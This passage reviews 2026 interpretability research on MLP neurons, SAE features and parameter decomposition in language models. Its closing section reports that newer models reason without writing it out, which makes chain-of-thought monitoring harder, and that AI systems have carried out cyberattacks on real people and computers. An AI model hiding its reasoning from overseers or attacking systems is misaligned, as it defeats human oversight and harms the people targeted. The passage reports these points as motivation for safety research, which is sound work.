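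A gated neuron can therefore push in two opposite directions, w and −w, which may promote quite different tokens. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. Neuron 2760, from the previous section, promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds a multiple of −w. Anyone who looked up the tokens that w promotes would be describing the wrong pole. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

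### Neuron circuits can be as small as SAE circuits

Earlier comparisons suggested that explaining a behaviour takes far more neurons than SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced much of this gap to which numbers counted as neurons. They used Llama 3.1 8B and sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" and not "has". They kept a small set of units (a circuit), replaced all other units of that type with their average values, and computed

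faithfulness = (lead with the circuit − lead with no units) / (normal lead − lead with no units)

where the lead is the logit of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. They also ablated the circuit alone, which should remove the lead if nothing important is missing from it.

Earlier studies had used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the down projection. Using the activations before the down projection instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The algebra above suggests why. A single active neuron adds a vector with nonzero entries in nearly all of the 4,096 output coordinates, so preserving its contribution would mean keeping nearly all of them.

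A better method of choosing the units closed the rest of the gap. With it, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on the agreement task, counting the same neuron at two tokens as two units. Arora and colleagues also used a task that asks for the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons for the intermediate step, the state, and changed the model's answer by steering them.

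However, the neurons in a small circuit may still be hard to describe. A neuron that helps with verb agreement could also do many unrelated things on other texts, and this test would not reveal them.

### How many neurons have one main job

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the neuron for cat faces and car fronts famous. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with a few minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and the remaining 2–4% are still unexplained. In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of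 neurons interpretable.

Some of that contrast comes from differences in tools and models, and some from how a job is defined. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so the number of jobs it has depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. The audit tool also wrongly marked some of the neuron's activations as unrelated. These came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough guide and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

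The essay attributes many odd combinations to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. This explanation makes the combination less arbitrary, but if the neuron still responds to all three, someone editing the model can't delete it without affecting them all.

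Cammarata also disputes the evidence that first persuaded many researchers of superposition. *Zoom In* showed a car detector in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Chris Olah, now says that no later neuron reads that combination. InceptionV1's last layer was also notoriously hard to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things.

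This removes a well-known example, but the toy networks in earlier sections do use superposition, and neurons in an image model are weak evidence about the residual stream of a language model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons, because having it everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, neurons could be readable even though directions in the residual stream, where many SAEs are trained, overlap.

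### Testing neuron descriptions by their effects

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests the claim more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. A separate shared expert processes every token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

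Tigges and colleagues then examined each neuron's job by tracing which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. They grouped the occasions when a neuron was active by how similar these connections were, and called each group a "mode". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping by connections is closer to the component reading than grouping by topic, because texts that look unrelated can involve the same computation. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

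AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions, and Tigges and colleagues tested them in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts.
- A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron was strongly active. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the restorable damage.
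- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is the least demanding because random texts contain few near misses, as with the "Paris" feature labelled "anything to do with France". The second is much more informative because it measures the effect on the model. Suppose ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible predictions would undo 0.008 of that increase. Recovering 73% of the 0.008 means the predictions undo about 0.006. The description then captures most of what matters about the neuron's strong activations, though not its weak ones.

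### What a neuron contributes, whatever activates it

Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons output by reading each output vector with the J-lens, which translates a vector at a middle layer into the tokens it tends to promote. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The "John" neuron shows why this figure can be so low even when inputs look mixed, since it adds the same name in both contexts.

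Researchers have moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This is some of the better evidence for consistency, since a fixed vector could in principle have a different meaning in each layer.

The result depends partly on the lens. The Jacobian describes how small changes at one layer affect the output, and the J-lens averages it over many token positions. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt this average. Even without this noise, the average could hide an effect that changes from prompt to prompt, as steering effects often do.

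Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods, and detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. Linear probes in AxBench were excellent at detection but poor at steering. We would expect this difference if later layers use what neurons write but don't use some of what probes rely on. Shone and Dunlap also chose neurons partly for what they contribute to the output, which probably improved steering.

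### Larger models need more neurons per token

The sparsity result from Goodfire comes from a single model. To see whether it holds more widely, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The test fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. These are the results for dense models, which have no experts:

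| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

As Gemma 3 models get larger, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so a full account of any one prediction includes more neurons. Even 21.5% is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, though their figure leaves out the shared expert. When the shared expert's neurons are included, the Goodfire procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons by inneratom-ai's calculation, although ranking all the neurons together lowers the requirement to 12%.

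This is all consistent with the claim that each neuron has one main job. A prediction could depend on 286,000 small contributions, each with an accurate description. But nobody could read an explanation that long, so researchers would still need a way to group or rank the neurons.

Expert routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only French text to one expert, a neuron in that expert that responds to any noun will look like a neuron for French nouns. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with an ordinary clustering method and found that neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. This check did not include the Qwen model that Goodfire studied, where routing depends less on which token is being routed.

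Readable units may also fail to explain the behaviour that people most want to understand. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in new situations, and should at least tell us more than reading the prompt would. testingthewaters proposes testing neuron descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. These are good tests of the view that features are components, because a description that only fits common text should fail some of them.

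### Reading an SAE feature's role from weights

Weights can also help with features that are not neurons. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predict a feature's role from the weights it meets, without running the model on any text. For a feature with encoder vector e and decoder vector d, they compute three things:

- The dot product of e with each token's embedding shows which input tokens tend to activate the feature.
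- The dot product of d with each column of the unembedding matrix shows which output tokens the feature promotes.
- Multiplying d by the next layer's attention weights shows whether the feature changes what a token attends to, or how much attention it attracts.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens are similar to one another and its scores concentrate on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". Judged by output tokens, about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models were semantic. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last. Features tied to input tokens were common in the early layers and nearly vanished after the first third of the network. This agrees with Arad and colleagues' division between input and output features. The percentages depend on the cutoffs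 Liu and Deng chose, but the trends with depth were similar under other cutoffs.

To test the predictions, they set each of 100 semantic features per layer to zero on the prompts that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of the feature's top token. For comparison, they deleted a non-semantic feature of matching size that was active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. Median changes ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 logits for semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones.

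The prediction from weights therefore holds when the rest of the model is running, but the test is fairly easy to pass. As in the deletion tests on single-token features, subtracting such a vector directly lowers the token's logit unless later layers undo the change, and the experiment shows that they mostly don't. It provides less evidence about most features, whose effects may run through attention or later MLP blocks.

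A feature's connections to later features can help predict whether it will affect the answer. A 2026 post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread points out that two features can be active on the same prompt but connect to different later features, so that only one affects the answer. The post ranks each feature's later connections by their weights and by how often the two connected features are active together. Giving a language model this ranking modestly improved its predictions of which feature would steer a given prompt.

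The activity data matter because weights alone suggest too many connections. The strength of the connection between an earlier feature and a later one is roughly the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. In a crowded residual stream, unrelated vectors overlap, so a "Paris" feature may have a sizeable connection to a feature for enzymes even if the two are never active together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) uses the term "interference weights" for connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused across millions of tokens. Such connections might also carry hidden effects when an intervention activates features in unusual combinations, though Turner and colleagues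 studied ordinary data.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition applies the search for components to the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a version that recovered known mechanisms in toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a complete, though small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

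W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where Δ is a small remainder. Part c reads the score v_c·x from its input x and adds (v_c·x)u_c to the output. In the down projection, neurons are a special case in which each v_c picks out one activation and u_c is that neuron's output vector.

A second network predicts how much each part matters at each token, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. The parts are trained so that few are important at any one token and the model's output stays the same when each part is scaled by any number between its g_c and 1. Unimportant parts can therefore be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between, in any combination. There are too many combinations to check them all, so the method samples some at random and searches for others that change the output as much as possible.

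The requirement to cover any combination of deletions rules out two kinds of false component. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so both might count as unimportant under a weaker test. Deleting only one changes the logit by 5, so both count as important under this requirement. The requirement also rules out memorisation, in which the method creates a separate part for every text. Each part would work perfectly on its own, but leaving the others partly on would spoil the output.

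The decomposition had capacity for 38,912 parts and used about 10,000, with an average of 205 important at any one token. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied this capacity eightfold, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly stricter count. Transcoders trained on the same model used more entries whenever they had more capacity. The steady count is a clear advantage over dictionaries whose features split as the dictionary grows, but it doesn't by itself establish that the same parts appear in every run.

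The method finds fewer MLP parts than there are neurons, which Linsefors, a co-author, cites as evidence against superposition in neurons. In the second layer, for example, subtracting the attention parts from the total leaves 462 MLP parts, compared with 3,072 neurons. But some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on the sign of v_c·x, so the true number of mechanisms could be higher.

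The 205 parts also fail to account for a good deal of the model's performance. With only the important parts switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training compute. With the unimportant parts set randomly, the loss was 2.84, equivalent to the original model after 27% of its compute. A rise in loss of less than 5% can therefore mean a large drop in ability, which makes the 2.9% rise in the neuron experiments harder to dismiss as negligible.

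Deliberate attacks did much more damage. KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities move, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst combination and 25 after 160 steps. At 25, the altered model gives almost no probability to the tokens that were likely under the original. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but not complete robustness, because a deliberate search can exploit noise in circuits the model barely uses.

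Unlike the study of neurons, the method can be applied to attention layers, which have no neurons. Many heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query part and one key part, each spread across several heads, that together seem to produce this behaviour. Ablating the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating other query parts changed little. So a single component can span several of the units that engineers built into the network.

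They also edited by hand one part that matters after tokens that begin an emoticon, such as ":", changing its output vector so that the model would continue with "o". The change has the same form as a ROME edit, W′ = W + abᵀ, except that b is the part's own reading vector v_c. The edit worked as intended, with some side effects. A LoRA adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit but other text more, and one trained on 947 examples did better on both. Bushnaq and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because they chose the task knowing that the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons. It shows that someone can predict the effect of a lasting edit from a part's description, at least in a favourable case.

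### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced much of the early work on SAEs, used to aim to understand models completely by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has shifted its main focus towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

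One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is the growing need to investigate misbehaviour, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers, and to learn what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Both reasons explain why the work is urgent, and both would apply whether or not features are components. The new work still includes monitoring a model's internal activations, and a direction that reliably tracks a concept may be enough for that.
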